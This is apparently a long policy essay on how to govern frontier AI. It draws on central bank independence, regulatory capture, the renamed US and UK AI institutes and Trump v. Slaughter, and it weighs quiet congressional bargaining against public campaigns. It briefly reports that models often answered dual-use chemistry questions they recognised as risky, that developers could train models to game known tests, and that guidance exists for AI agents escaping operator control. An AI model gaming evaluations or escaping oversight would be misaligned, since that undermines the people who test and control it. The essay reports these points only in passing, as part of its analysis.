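Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. This roughly matches the model's prediction that the extra inflation does not raise output.

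Critics doubt that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, demands an independent central bank and protects anti-inflation policy. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished an inflationary government whatever the central bank's legal status. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little after accounting for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation. In developing countries, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence did not predict inflation, but frequent replacement of the central bank's governor did.

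Turkey illustrates that last finding. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, although the central bank was still formally independent. Annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022. World energy prices explain part of the rise, but inflation in most other countries stayed far lower.

The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that if a government cannot be trusted to keep a promise about inflation, it may not keep its promise to leave the central bank alone either. Delegation then moves the commitment problem without solving it. The promise of independence may be more believable because dismissing a central bank governor is public and alarms investors within hours. Dismissing an AI regulator might have no such immediate effect.

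### Tucker's conditions applied to frontier AI

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worried that independent agencies had acquired powers that nobody had properly justified. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he sets out conditions that a policy area should meet before a legislature hands it to officials whom politicians cannot direct. In his view, a policy area that fails any important condition should stay under political control.

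| Tucker's condition | Monetary policy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes, typically 2% inflation | No agreed goal, and no accepted measure of safety |
| Public preferences are fairly stable | Mostly | Stable about avoiding catastrophe, less so about pace and jobs |
| Politicians would struggle to keep to the policy themselves | Yes | Probably, when a valuable model awaits release |
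| The tools are likely to work, and outside experts can check | Mostly | Tests are immature, and many experts work for developers |
| The agency need not make big choices about values, distribution or political power | Disputed, especially since 2008 | Hard to avoid if it controls the pace of release |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes, through regular hearings | Weak while many committees share the subject |
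| The post brings enough public esteem to motivate its holders | Yes | Unclear, and developers pay far more |

Of these conditions, the need for a checkable goal is the hardest to meet for AI. Suppose Congress told an agency to prevent catastrophes, and the chance of one was 1% a year. Without the agency, the country would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If an excellent agency halved the risk, the chance would rise to about 95%. Congress could therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the agency was doing its job, whereas a central bank's critics can check the inflation figures every month.

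Congress could choose a measurable substitute, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone make a chemical weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an attempt to measure something close to this. Scale AI built 600 questions with the Commerce Department's testers about chemistry work that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and their judgements of severity differed considerably from the experts'.

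That is useful information, but nobody knows how to convert 67% on a chemistry test into a probability of an attack. Developers can also train models to do well on a test once they know its contents, which is why Scale keeps the questions secret. Inflation statistics have a similar problem, but shoppers do not change their behavior to distort them.

Tucker's conditions allow some kinds of AI agency. They suggest that an independent body could measure what models can do, while elected politicians decide how much risk to accept and what to delay for the sake of safety. That body would still need protection from people who would prefer different results. But it would have less power than most advocates of an expert agency have in mind, because decisions that must be made quickly would return to the legislature.

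### Experts predict social effects poorly

In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman disputes the assumption that experts know enough to manage society. He argues that a technocrat has to know which social problems are real and serious, what causes them, which remedies will work, and what drawbacks those remedies will have, including unintended ones. This all depends on predicting how people will behave. People act on their own interpretations of their situations, and those interpretations vary in ways an observer can't see. Past statistics don't solve this, because people's ideas may change.

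An agency regulating frontier models would have to predict how developers would respond to its rules. If it required tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, some developers would comply, others might keep just under the limit, and others might put more computing power into running a model after training. Even an agency with excellent chemists could misjudge how many would do each. Experts have generally not predicted such things well. Philip Tetlock followed forecasts by 284 political and economic specialists for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that simple statistical rules did better.

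Defenders of agencies can reply that legislators have to make the same predictions with less information. Friedman agrees and criticises voters and politicians on the same grounds. He prefers to let people leave bad arrangements, as a customer leaves a shop. That works poorly for a technology whose accidents would hurt bystanders. I think many defenders would say a better reply is that agencies can correct mistakes sooner than legislatures can.

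That holds only if an agency can tell when it has made one, which brings back the trouble with measuring safety.

### Choosing which risks to test is a value judgement

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, argues in her 2003 essay *Technologies of Humility* that formal methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis look neutral but depend on someone's earlier decision about what counts as the problem. She wants officials to ask openly how they have framed an issue, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what people have learned from earlier failures. Citizens without technical training can help answer all four questions.

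The mandate of the American testing centre, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an example of framing. It directs staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Job losses and surveillance are not on the list, and even a very serious danger may not qualify if nobody has yet demonstrated it. These priorities may be sensible for a small staff, but choosing them was not a purely technical decision.

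Every institution has to frame its work, and a legislature can do so as narrowly as an agency, so Jasanoff's point is not a reason to keep experts out. But it weakens the claim that politicians can set a goal once and leave the rest to experts, because someone has to decide again what to measure whenever the technology changes.

### Agencies can serve the companies they regulate

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Few people outside an industry follow its regulator closely, while the companies deal with it every day and may later hire its staff. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency lacked the staff and the detailed knowledge to do all of it itself.

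An AI agency would start with the same weakness. The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its conclusions can stop cooperating. The centre also relies on Scale for the chemistry benchmark, and Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. That is overstated, because the government also runs its own evaluations, but outsiders can't rely on any that they never see.

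Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reply that critics allege capture far more often than they prove it, and that it comes in degrees. Publishing results, paying for independent tests and limiting staff moves between agency and industry can all reduce it, but an agency can use these remedies only if politicians give it enough money and independence. Legislatures are not obviously safer from capture, since large majorities of both parties voted for what the banks wanted in 1999.

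### Two AI institutes after a change of government

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute during an international AI safety summit in Britain. The institute's staff were to develop safety and testing standards, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and study emerging risks and known harms. The institute resulted from Biden's executive order and had no statute of its own.

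In June 2025, after Trump returned to office, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission continued with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

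The two lists of tasks give each of them some support. Both include voluntary agreements and tests for dangerous capabilities. The later list omits authenticating AI-generated content, and Lutnick added evaluating adversaries' systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In May 2026 the centre made further agreements to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). So an administration hostile to regulation still found the centre's expertise useful.

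The centre's independence fared worse. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre still issued guidance. In October it worked with two federal security agencies to write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

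By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials under two presidential advisers, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026). A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that proximity to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics feared that officials would alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Both outcomes are possible. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026),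 but a statute would not by itself stop a president from choosing the centre's leaders.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in the same month of 2023, under a Conservative government. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain therefore narrowed its institute's remit too, but a new name does not in itself show that a government has given up on testing. The institute continued to publish, including a report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025.

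One difference is funding. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Neither institute can block a model, and no statute protected either one when its government changed, so law does not explain why the British one came through the change more smoothly. Support from both main British parties may be part of the reason. Britain also has fewer large AI developers of its own to offend, which makes it easier to fund a critic of the industry.

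### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Under a 1914 statute a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Their dismissal letters cited only the administration's priorities, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). A district court ordered the government to reinstate one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

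On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to him and he must be free to remove them. Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result on democratic grounds, saying that officials answer to the president "and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the president's authority to remove officials "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (Common Dreams, *Supreme Court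 Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

The decision formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections against removal, and the Congressional Research Service expects most of their members to lose them. The court treated agencies as exercising executive power when they make binding rules for private parties, judge cases internally or sue on the government's behalf. It left open how far presidents may directly remove lower-ranking officials.

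The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court cited the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, because it was based on the administration's failure to let the Fed governor Lisa Cook argue her case. In her dissent, Sotomayor asked why monetary policy alone should escape the rule. The economic argument for independence rests on the Fed, but Congress probably can't copy that institution for AI, because a new agency would have no long history.

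American law seems to prevent Congress from giving an AI agency both independence and real power. A regulator that could fine a developer or order it to hold back a model would be exercising executive power, so a president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will. The leaders of a body that only tested models, with developers' agreement, might still be protected from removal, because the court left open that possibility for agencies with no executive power.

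Congress has some ways around this, such as a rule that a commission can act only with a minimum number of members or with votes from both parties. Whether that would help depends on what happens when the commission can't act. For example, a five-member commission might need four votes to act and reserve two seats for the minority party. If the president fired those two members, the other three couldn't act. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the firings would suit a president who wants no regulation. But if developers need the commission's approval first, the firings would stop every release, and developers would press the president to fill the seats.

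## The case for quiet negotiation out of public view

If a president can dismiss the head of any AI agency with real power, Congress has a reason to settle more of the details itself. Some people who work on AI policy think Congress could do this well, but only if it acts before most voters take an interest and the parties choose sides. They accept the middle version of the dependence claim, because elected politicians would still make the rules. They disagree with advocates of broad public coalitions about how to get the votes.

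### Why attention might spoil AI policy

Anton Leicht's *Seductive Salience* starts from the premise that the effects of AI are hard to see. Its benefits mostly arrive indirectly, through faster drug discovery or slightly higher growth, and few voters will credit AI with either. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with a biological attack, may come with little warning. Voters will notice the data centres, the share prices and the stories about job losses. Leicht expects most of them to conclude that AI is a big deal without knowing in what way.

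That leaves politicians free to blame AI for almost anything. If high interest rates push up unemployment, voters may still hold AI responsible. Politicians also tend to fit a newly popular subject into arguments they were already making. Sanders has attacked large corporations for decades and came to support a pause in AI development. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator hostile to the big technology companies, became a critic of AI developers. Leicht concludes that support for regulation will depend on whether voters accept such links and how unhappy they are about the economy or the culture, and only weakly on how dangerous the models are. The exit poll from November 2026 is at least consistent with this, since some voters who called AI and data centres important may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

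Leicht thinks public attention is sometimes useful. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs to AI would never pass without public pressure. Jobs will probably become a prominent issue whatever anyone does, so he advises people to prepare for it. For example, someone who fears a badly designed tax on AI use could persuade likely populists now that a higher corporate income tax would be just as popular and do less damage. Attention is also effective at stopping proposals. Artists in Nashville and people who fear human extinction both opposed proposals in Congress to block state AI laws. A shared objection was enough for that, but the two groups have since had trouble agreeing on what they want.

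Public attention harms measures that backfire if the details are wrong. Leicht puts international treaties and rules for frontier models in this group. For example, a heavy-handed rule on releasing models might lead developers to keep their best ones for internal use, where the public has even less influence over them.

How much this matters depends on what a bad law does. Suppose a careful bill would cut some risk by 20% and has a 30% chance of passing quietly, for an expected cut of 6%. A public campaign raises the chance of a law to 70%, but half of the laws passed this way are botched. If a botched law increases the risk by 10%, the campaign's expected cut is only 3.5%. If a botched law does nothing, the expected cut is 7% and the campaign is the better choice. Leicht's advice therefore makes most sense where a botched law does harm. Such harm is plausible for limits on releasing models,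 but less so for incident reporting, where a clumsy law would mostly waste time. He also grants that people who think disaster very likely may prefer to gamble.

### How closed policy communities break open

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a similar change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), written to explain why American policy on a subject can stay almost the same for decades and then change completely within a few years. They argued that most of the time a small community of officials, committee members and companies runs a policy area, and outsiders leave it alone because it seems technical and beneficial. Then a disaster, or a critic who describes the problem in a new way, draws in other people. These newcomers take the matter to committees, courts or agencies that the old community doesn't control, and it becomes part of general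 politics.

Baumgartner and Jones followed several issues over much of the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and nuclear power. For each, they counted articles in press indexes, judged from the titles whether the coverage was favourable, and compared the results with the number and subject of congressional hearings. Coverage of pesticides was mostly favourable after the Second World War, when the Department of Agriculture promoted and regulated them. The coverage turned hostile from the late 1950s, and committees with no ties to farming began to hold hearings. In 1970 Richard Nixon moved pesticide regulation to the new Environmental Protection Agency, which banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

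Counts like these show when things changed better than they show why. They do support Leicht's view that policy becomes less predictable once specialists no longer control a subject. But Baumgartner and Jones also found that closed communities tend to form amid enthusiasm for a new industry, when few people ask about its harms. The specialists who ran pesticide policy quietly allowed heavy use of DDT for about 25 years. A quiet settlement on AI could be similarly biased towards the industry, and critics might overturn it just as suddenly.

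### Secret Congress

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias made the best-known version of the claim about Congress in 2021, in Slow Boring's *The rise and importance of Secret Congress*. They argue that Congress passes bipartisan laws "not despite a lack of public attention, but because of it". Voters credit the president when a famous bill passes, so a member of the other party who votes for it helps a rival and may face a challenger in the next primary. The same member can vote for a bill that hardly anyone has heard of and still claim some credit at home.

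Bazelon and Yglesias contrast obscure bills that became law with well-known bills on gun control, immigration and the minimum wage that failed. The successes include a rewrite of federal school policy and a $305 billion transport act from Obama's last two years, and tougher rules on shell companies and $35 billion for clean energy research from Trump's first term. But this list can't show that obscure bills have better odds, because it leaves out the obscure bills that die in committee.

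One of their main examples is also shaky. They wrote that a little-noticed water bill had provided $175 billion for public water systems. A reader of Slow Boring objected that the bill only authorised spending and appropriated no money. It had also passed only the Senate. Congress enacted much of it that November as part of Biden's infrastructure law, which newspapers had covered all year and 19 Republican senators voted for. Daniel Stid, who also believes in a "secret" Congress, lists that law among its achievements, along with the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022, which was also widely known. His version seems to be about members negotiating in private, even when the subject is well known.

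### What happens when a president takes a side

Frances Lee has better data on part of this mechanism. Her *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) argues that because the president is the most visible leader of a party, both parties have a stake in whether his proposals succeed, whatever they contain. Ezra Klein described her evidence in the *New Yorker*, in a passage reprinted by Longreads. She built a database of 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, nearly 4,000 of them on matters with no obvious ideological content, such as a mission to Mars. Those votes split along party lines about a third of the time if the president had taken no position, and more than half the time if he had. Votes on ideological subjects such as taxes usually split the parties anyway, but the split was wider when the president intervened.

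Presidents may take positions mainly on issues the parties were about to fight over, which would produce the same pattern. Lee reduces this problem by comparing votes on similar subjects and analysing the ideological ones separately, but she can't eliminate it. Her result is also about presidents, not attention in general. An issue could be prominent without dividing the parties if the president stayed out of it, which helps explain how AI could matter to many voters in September 2026 while both parties were still split internally.

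Party loyalty has grown since the period Lee's data cover. According to Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025* (2026), 96% of Senate Republicans and 95% of House Republicans backed Trump on votes where he had a position. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Republicans won 577 of the 616 Senate votes in 2025 in which most of one party opposed most of the other. These figures exaggerate the difficulty an obscure bill would face. The political scientist Steven Smith told NOTUS, in *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees*, that much of the Senate's voting record now consists of nominations, spending bills and budget measures. Uncontroversial bills often pass without a recorded vote.

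### Who wins when voters are not watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." If he is right, negotiating an AI law out of public view gives an advantage to the companies the law is meant to restrain.

His main evidence concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers. He compared the rules on takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, interviewing participants and tracing each decision step by step. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book. French managers had come to accept an active market in takeovers and German managers had not, and each country's rules matched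 its managers' preferences. Other scholars had attributed the differences between countries to which party governed or which interest groups had formed an alliance, but Culpepper found that neither explained them.

The Dutch case is the most useful one for AI. In 1997 a committee chaired by a former chief executive drew up a voluntary code for companies. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on the committee, but unions did not. Companies ignored almost all of the code's 40 recommendations, and finance scholars now cite it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper argues that the managers did not fail, because their first priority was to keep their defences against takeovers, and they kept them while the committee was at work.

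Managers can do this because takeover law bores most voters, so a politician gains little by mastering it. Legislators and journalists defer to people who already understand the subject, and those people also sit on the working groups that draft the rules. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) attributes managers' influence to this deference and to their skill at lobbying rather than to campaign donations.

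Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, about which voters have strong opinions. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he notes that Swiss business was united against a popular initiative on executive pay and lost. The comparison is important because attention was low and managers won in all four takeover cases, so those cases alone can't show that attention makes a difference. But pay also differs from takeover law in other ways, such as being easier to understand and easier to resent.

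Leicht and Culpepper can both be right, because Culpepper explains who gets their way, while Leicht worries about whether a law is well made. An AI law negotiated out of public view could be precise and still favour developers. Open political conflict could lead to a law that restrains them, but does so clumsily.

### Whether the takeover cases apply to AI

Leicht rejects the comparison with earlier fights between small campaign groups and rich industries. He says AI safety advocates are well funded, have people in Washington and produce good policy ideas, so they can bargain with the industry as near equals. His reply would be strong if business influence came from money, but on Culpepper's account it depends more on legislators' deference, which donations do little to buy.

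Safety advocates had that deference for a while. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht recalls that in 2023 politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed expert briefings. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before he set up the British institute. By the time the essay was written, politicians thought they understood the subject and could look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation. Developers still know things about their own models that no outsider does, so the balance of expertise has probably moved towards them.

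Danish trade unions are a more encouraging example. Culpepper (2021) cites research by Christian Lyhne Ibsen and colleagues, who argue that Denmark's dominant unions draw some of their political strength from quiet politics. So business is not the only group that can use it. But Danish unions have long had places in the institutions where these bargains happen, and their members can strike. The same research also shows that business gains from drawing pragmatic union leaders into the political elite. AI safety groups cannot call a strike, and they might keep their access to negotiations by asking for less.

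AI developers also disagree with one another more than Dutch managers did. Amodei asked for limits that other executives resisted, or accepted only later. Divided industries are weaker, as British banks were after the financial crisis (Culpepper 2021). Once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose harsh reforms, each large bank fought for the version that suited its own structure. A government could exploit similar divisions among AI companies, but it would have to watch for a leading developer that supports a rule mainly because its rivals would find it harder to meet.

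Problems that get little public attention can also go unaddressed. Culpepper said in an interview that members of Congress proposed around 200 food hygiene laws between 1880 and 1900, and all of them failed (Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*). Congress acted in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with the meatpacking industry.

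Leicht answers that companies should compromise now because they will get much worse rules once the public is angry. California's privacy law is a good example of such a bargain. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. The property developer Alastair Mactaggart then pushed for a state referendum on privacy, and technology companies chose to negotiate a law with legislators instead. When later amendments threatened to weaken that law, Mactaggart won a 2020 referendum that protected it.

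The companies negotiated because Mactaggart could credibly threaten a public vote. If every safety advocate kept quiet, as Leicht also urges in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, developers would have less reason to give anything up, so the quiet negotiators would still need the campaigners he criticises.

### The democratic objection

Leicht admits that his plan delays the public's say, and that this troubles him. He would give politicians until at least the next presidential election to produce something. He argues that voters elect representatives to work on problems during their term and can judge the results afterwards. That is a fair description of representative government. Legislators pass most laws without voters following the details, and few people think those laws illegitimate.

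But voters can only judge a record they know about, and Leicht wants to keep AI out of campaigns for as long as possible. Judging afterwards also works badly for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as allowing a developer to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download. Leicht also suggests that AI groups on both sides use their political spending to steer politicians towards other subjects. Representatives may have a right to try out a solution before the public weighs in, but it doesn't follow that donors may decide what representatives talk about.

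### Negotiating quietly about a prominent issue

By November 2026 AI as a whole was no longer a quiet issue in the United States, though attention might fade again. Articles in the special issue *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* argue that people make policy areas prominent and that none is prominent by nature. Culpepper partly disagrees, saying that voters in most places care about matters such as immigration and income tax, though their interest rises and falls. AI could follow either pattern, and a year without a serious incident would probably reduce public interest in it.

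Members of Congress can still negotiate in private about a subject that has public attention. In 2021 and 2022 the parties fought openly over voting rights, and the Democrats' main bill failed in the Senate. Bazelon and Yglesias had advised Biden to stay out of electoral reform and let the centrist Democrat Joe Manchin seek a modest change, though they doubted it would work. Manchin and the Republican Susan Collins then led talks on a narrower problem, the outdated law on how Congress counts presidential electors' votes. Congress passed their fix in December 2022. It prevented one way of overturning an election but did not settle the rest of the dispute.

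Bargains like that may be harder to reach now. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat who has taken part in bipartisan negotiations since 2009, told NOTUS that good-faith talks in Congress have broken down. Trump's opinion of AI guardrails is also widely known. If Lee's pattern holds, a bill has better prospects when Trump never mentions it, and he is less likely to mention a bill on testing methods than one that slows developers down.

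The bill to write the federal testing centre into law is a natural candidate, since a House committee has already approved it. Few people oppose such an obscure bill, but its obscurity also gives the Speaker little reason to give it floor time. The summer's 11 AI bills were still waiting for floor time in mid-September. Members often solve this by putting a minor measure inside a large bill that Congress has to pass. The rules on shell companies that Bazelon and Yglesias praise became law this way, as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill over other matters, and Congress overrode him.

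Quiet negotiation works for measures that cost little. The testing centre has a small budget, and no company loses a product because of it. Leicht warned in his earlier essay that a costly policy gives one side an incentive to make it a public issue and score political points. Delaying a frontier model by six months could cost its developer billions of dollars. A company facing that loss can make the negotiation public just by calling a friendly senator or a reporter.

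## The case for public campaigns and open party conflict

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight. The crowd that gathers is stronger than either fighter, so the result depends on how many bystanders join in and which side they take. The losing fighter has every reason to call for help, while the winner wants the crowd to stay out of it. Schattschneider expected any losing side to act this way, as a company does when it fears losing a private negotiation and calls a reporter.

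Suppose that in the 1880s the only railway near a farm charges too much to carry wheat. A farmer who bargains alone will have to pay the high rate. If farmers persuade a legislature to cap freight rates, the railway's power over each of them matters much less. Schattschneider thought that people who call a dispute private, or too technical for outsiders, often benefit from keeping others out of it.

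He did not think interest groups could do this for most people. Business and the well-off dominated organised lobbying, and he guessed that about 90% of the population could not take part in it. He put more hope in parties because each person's vote counts equally in an election. A party that wants to govern has to seek millions of supporters, and it can offer them a simple choice that they can make without studying every bill.

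People who want stricter rules for AI have some reason to think they are losing in private. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did. Schattschneider's theory suggests that these critics should bring more people into the fight. But he also warned that newcomers bring their own grievances, so the fight may become about something else.

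### Across both parties, or through one

A cross-party campaign tries to make a measure popular with both sides' voters, so that no legislator loses by supporting it. A campaign to win over one party tries to make the measure part of what that party stands for. If this works, the party's leaders will give the measure floor time when they hold power, and members who oppose it will risk losing a primary.

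The case for working across parties is strong for the next two years, because any AI bill will need either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. If the cause isn't tied to either party, politicians also have no partisan reason to reject it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate change had become polarised in America and that his cause must avoid this "at all costs".

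The founder of another group, Sapiens First, argues in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that a broad coalition has to include people who dislike one another's ideas. The founder cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The post also mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but only to show that movements change politics, and it wrongly calls Lyndon Johnson, the president who signed the act, a conservative. The act is a closer parallel for Congress because it passed with votes from both parties. Southern Democrats filibustered the bill, and 27 of the 33 Republican senators voted for it.

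The case for winning over one party is that a measure everyone mildly favours can be postponed indefinitely. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman argued in *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) that organised labour gained lasting influence over the Democrats, and the Christian right over the Republicans, by supplying votes, money and volunteers that the party could not easily replace. In return, both movements gave up some of their more radical aims. Labour's record also shows the risk that the other party will reverse a movement's gains when it takes power. A Democratic Congress guaranteed workers' right to organise in 1935. Republicans won Congress in 1946 and restricted unions the next year, overriding President Harry Truman's veto with the help of many Democrats, although most of the 1935 law survived.

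AI campaigners are trying both approaches. In October 2026 the group Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A threat from progressives mostly puts pressure on Democrats. Earlier that year, conservative groups had formed their own alliance on behalf of children, workers and creators (Transformer, *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*). Two campaigns that each work on one party could together win a majority without sharing a platform. They could also produce two rival bills that neither side will give up.

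### The turn to mass organising

Kuperman (2026) argued for electoral politics in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early worry about AI catastrophe developed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had argued that strict global regulation was humanity's best and perhaps only chance of surviving AI. Kuperman is less sure that AI threatens extinction, but he asked how anyone expected to get such regulation without a political movement behind it.

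He thought many readers were waiting for a frightening demonstration or a wave of layoffs to convince politicians. He answered that Congress often ignores even popular ideas when no member's seat depends on them. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it since 1999, and it is still in place. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it only in 2016, and the agency did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024.

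These cases show that popularity is not enough, but it is less clear what else is needed. The embargo has lasted partly because many Cuban American voters in Florida cared about it more than its opponents did, which supports Kuperman's argument. The asbestos case supports the argument for quiet negotiation. The 2016 law passed the House by 403 votes to 12 after years of bargaining among the chemical industry, environmental groups and members of both parties, and no mass campaign forced it through.

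Kuperman wants Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, to run for president. One commenter objected that a 10% chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins is better than a 1% chance of electing a committed outsider. Kuperman replied that the outsider's campaign would help persuade the other candidates by showing them how many voters cared. That works only if the outsider does reasonably well, because winning just 1% of a primary vote would give them a reason to ignore the subject.

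Others want to organise far beyond the people who already fear extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. He would start with the people AI already hurts, because he thinks they will fight hardest. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but would first approach parents and people who live near planned data centres.

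Irreplaceable, a group that veterans of the climate movement launched in August 2026, is organising along these lines. It demands "a say, a stake and a slowdown", meaning public control over how AI is used, an economy that does not serve only AI companies, and a stop to systems that could threaten humanity's existence. It planned a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October with partners that included the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Irreplaceable calls its supporters "everyday Americans", but these partners are all on the political left.

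In December, Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write a good law. But a compulsory pause would itself need a law, or an order from a president who has rejected a slowdown. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* schedules new federal legislation for 2029, under the next president, with binding rules by 1 January 2030. Anyone who thinks the danger is a year or two away would need something sooner.

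### Which messages move people

Sherman's advice to start with children and other familiar worries has some support from surveys. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

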